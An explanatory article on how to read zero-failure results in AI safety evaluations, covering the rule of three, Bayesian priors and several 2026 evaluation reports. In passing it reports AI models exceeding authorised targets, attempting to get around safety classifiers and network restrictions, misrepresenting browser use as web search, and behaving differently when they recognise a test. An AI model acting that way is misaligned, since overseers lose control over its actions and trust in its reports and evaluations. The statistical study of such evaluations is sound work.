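For n trials with no failures, the bound is close to 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. Doctors have used it for complications that haven't yet occurred. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the discussion to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed in 1983 that seeing no events doesn't show that the risk is zero. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is higher, at 3.6%, because it may fall below the true rate in at most 2.5% of tests, not 5%.

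The 95% again describes the procedure, so it doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that this model's rate is below 2.95%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which uses the same bound for false alarms by a detector of AI-written text, calculates that 2,995 clean documents would bring the bound below 0.1%. It is unusually explicit that the bound gives no posterior probability and doesn't predict that there will be no errors.

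An evaluator can also use the bound as a pass mark. If a model must complete 299 trials without a failure, one with a failure rate of 1% or more will pass at most 5% of the time. But safer models often fail this test too. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that a process with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, would pass only 22% of the time.

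### What the prior adds when nothing has gone wrong

With a uniform prior on the failure rate, the posterior after 100 clean trials is Beta(1, 101), and its 95% upper bound is 2.92%. This is almost the same as the confidence bound, but it is a probability statement about this model's failure rate. Jeffreys' prior, which puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100%, lowers the bound to about 1.9%. The probability that the rate is below 1% is 64% under the uniform prior and 84% under Jeffreys' prior.

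More trials don't remove this disagreement if none of them fail. After 10,000 clean trials, the upper bounds are 0.030% and 0.019%, so the uniform prior's bound is still more than 50% higher. With 50 failures in 5,000 trials, the two bounds differ by only about 1%. Clean trials rule out high failure rates but hardly distinguish between low ones. For example, the probability of 100 clean trials is 90.5% if the model fails once in 1,000 attempts and 99.9% if it fails once in 100,000. In that range, the posterior keeps nearly the same shape as the prior.

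Someone who thinks the model may be incapable of the failure can put part of the prior at exactly zero, much as Jeffreys did for laws without exceptions, and spread the rest uniformly. If p₀ is the prior probability of a zero rate, then after n clean trials it becomes

p₀ / ( p₀ + (1 − p₀)/(n + 1) )

Even a 10% prior probability that the failure rate is zero rises to 92% after 100 trials without a failure. The next table shows the effect on the bound and on the chance of a further run without failures, which people often want to predict. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues argue that engineers use "reliability" to mean this chance, and not just the failure rate.

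| Prior | 95% upper bound | Rate below 1% | Next 100 trials clean | Next million clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.92% | 64% | 50% | 0.01% |
| Jeffreys | 1.9% | 84% | 71% | 1% |
| 10% at zero, rest uniform | 0.5% | 97% | 96% | 92% |
| 50% at zero, rest uniform | 0% | 99.6% | 99.5% | 99% |

After the same 100 trials, a million clean uses can seem almost impossible or almost certain, depending on the prior. The test doesn't favor either conclusion, so anyone who uses a prior with a lump at zero needs a separate reason for it. For a language model, that reason is often missing. A model that samples from all possible next words gives each one some probability, so a failure that consists of writing certain text has a tiny but positive rate. A lump at zero is easier to defend if another part of the system, such as a missing permission, makes the failure impossible.

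The prior can also have a large effect in the opposite direction. Hariri and colleagues give each question its own uniform prior and average the results. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests ten times each and refuses in all 1,000 trials. Their formula estimates an average failure rate of 8.3%, with a 95% credible interval from 6.8% to 9.8%. A single uniform prior on the overall rate would give an upper bound of 0.3%.

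This happens because 100 separate uniform priors almost guarantee an average close to 50% before any data are collected. That does no harm in rankings, which are what Hariri and colleagues mainly want, because it shifts every model's average in the same way, but it would be badly misleading as a statement about safety.

Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, also use a separate prior for each request, but for a question that suits it better. They estimate how many requests have a refusal probability above some level, such as 95%. With a uniform prior and ten refusals in ten runs, the probability that a given request exceeds that level is only 43%. Ten runs are too few to establish a 95% refusal rate for one particular request, even if the model seems very safe overall.

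### Reports of rare misbehaviour

Developers often report zeros as counts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which introduced a model released in September 2026, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. Astra did so in 0% of cases, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% without production safeguards. The improvement would be clear even from a small test, since 50 cases without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 5.8%. Lowering the bound to 0.3% would take 1,000 cases without a failure.

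Likewise, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports no instances of research sabotage by four models from Anthropic and OpenAI. This result describes only the tasks in the test. To turn it into a claim about the rate of sabotage, we need to know the number of independent trials and choose between the frequentist and Bayesian readings.

A small percentage can also look like an upper bound when it is an observed rate. Anthropic says that its monitoring of Claude Opus 5 in internal use caught attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, in "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions". This is how often the monitoring caught such behaviour. A 95% upper bound of 0.01% would also have to allow for failures that happened not to occur in the sample.

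Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, object to treating zero observed failures as a measurement, because "zero is not a rate". They fine-tuned a small model to write a more secure line of code. In 2,000 attempts each, the original and the fine-tuned model typically made no mistakes. When neither fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.15% for both, and with the same prior for both, the probability that fine-tuning lowered the failure rate is exactly 50%.

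With a few hundred thousand attempts, Reichherzer and colleagues did find an improvement, which they support by noting that the 95% intervals don't overlap. Requiring that is stricter than testing the difference at the 5% level, so their conclusion is safe. They call the bounds for zero failures "95% upper limits", which could mean either confidence bounds or Bayesian ones. For 2,000 attempts without a failure, a confidence bound and a Bayesian limit with a uniform prior are practically the same, but Jeffreys' prior would lower the limit to about 0.10%.

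*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) uses frequentist Clopper-Pearson intervals for the probability of harmful output and states that they are correct only up to the chosen confidence level. It also notes that the lower bound is zero whenever the sample contains no harmful output.

OpenAI researchers used both approaches in one study. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replayed real conversations with a new model, GPT-5.4, to forecast how it would misbehave after release. They also predicted that about 700,000 sampled turns of real use would reveal no new kind of misbehaviour with a rate of 0.00286% or more. They reached this threshold in three steps:

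1. They assumed that their audit would notice any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times.
2. At a rate of 0.00286%, the expected number of appearances is 20, and the chance of fewer than ten is 0.5%.
3. They allowed for up to ten new kinds, so the chance of missing at least one that common is at most 10 × 0.5% = 5%.

The audit found no such behaviour. The resulting 95% is a frequentist guarantee about the audit, not a 95% probability that GPT-5.4 is free of such behaviour. The threshold is almost seven times the rule-of-three bound for a single behaviour because it allows for several behaviours and for the possibility that the audit may miss rare ones.

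For known kinds of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues needed forecasts that were never zero, so they used the posterior mean under Jeffreys' prior, (K + ½)/(N + 1) for K cases in N turns. They name the prior and explain its role, so readers can tell which figures are Bayesian.

Sampling alone can't rule out the rarest risks. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers probabilities as low as one in a billion, and a 95% upper bound that low would require about 3 billion trials with no failures. Yet *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) warns that a model that seems safe in a small test may still reveal dangerous information when it handles billions of requests.

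All these bounds assume that the trials resemble real use. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this 21-fold error to differences between the simulated and real environments. An interval based on the number of trials would not account for those differences.

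A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. GPT-6 Astra showed higher rates of this recognition. The evaluator Apollo Research, quoted by the news site Transformer, concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about whether it is aligned.
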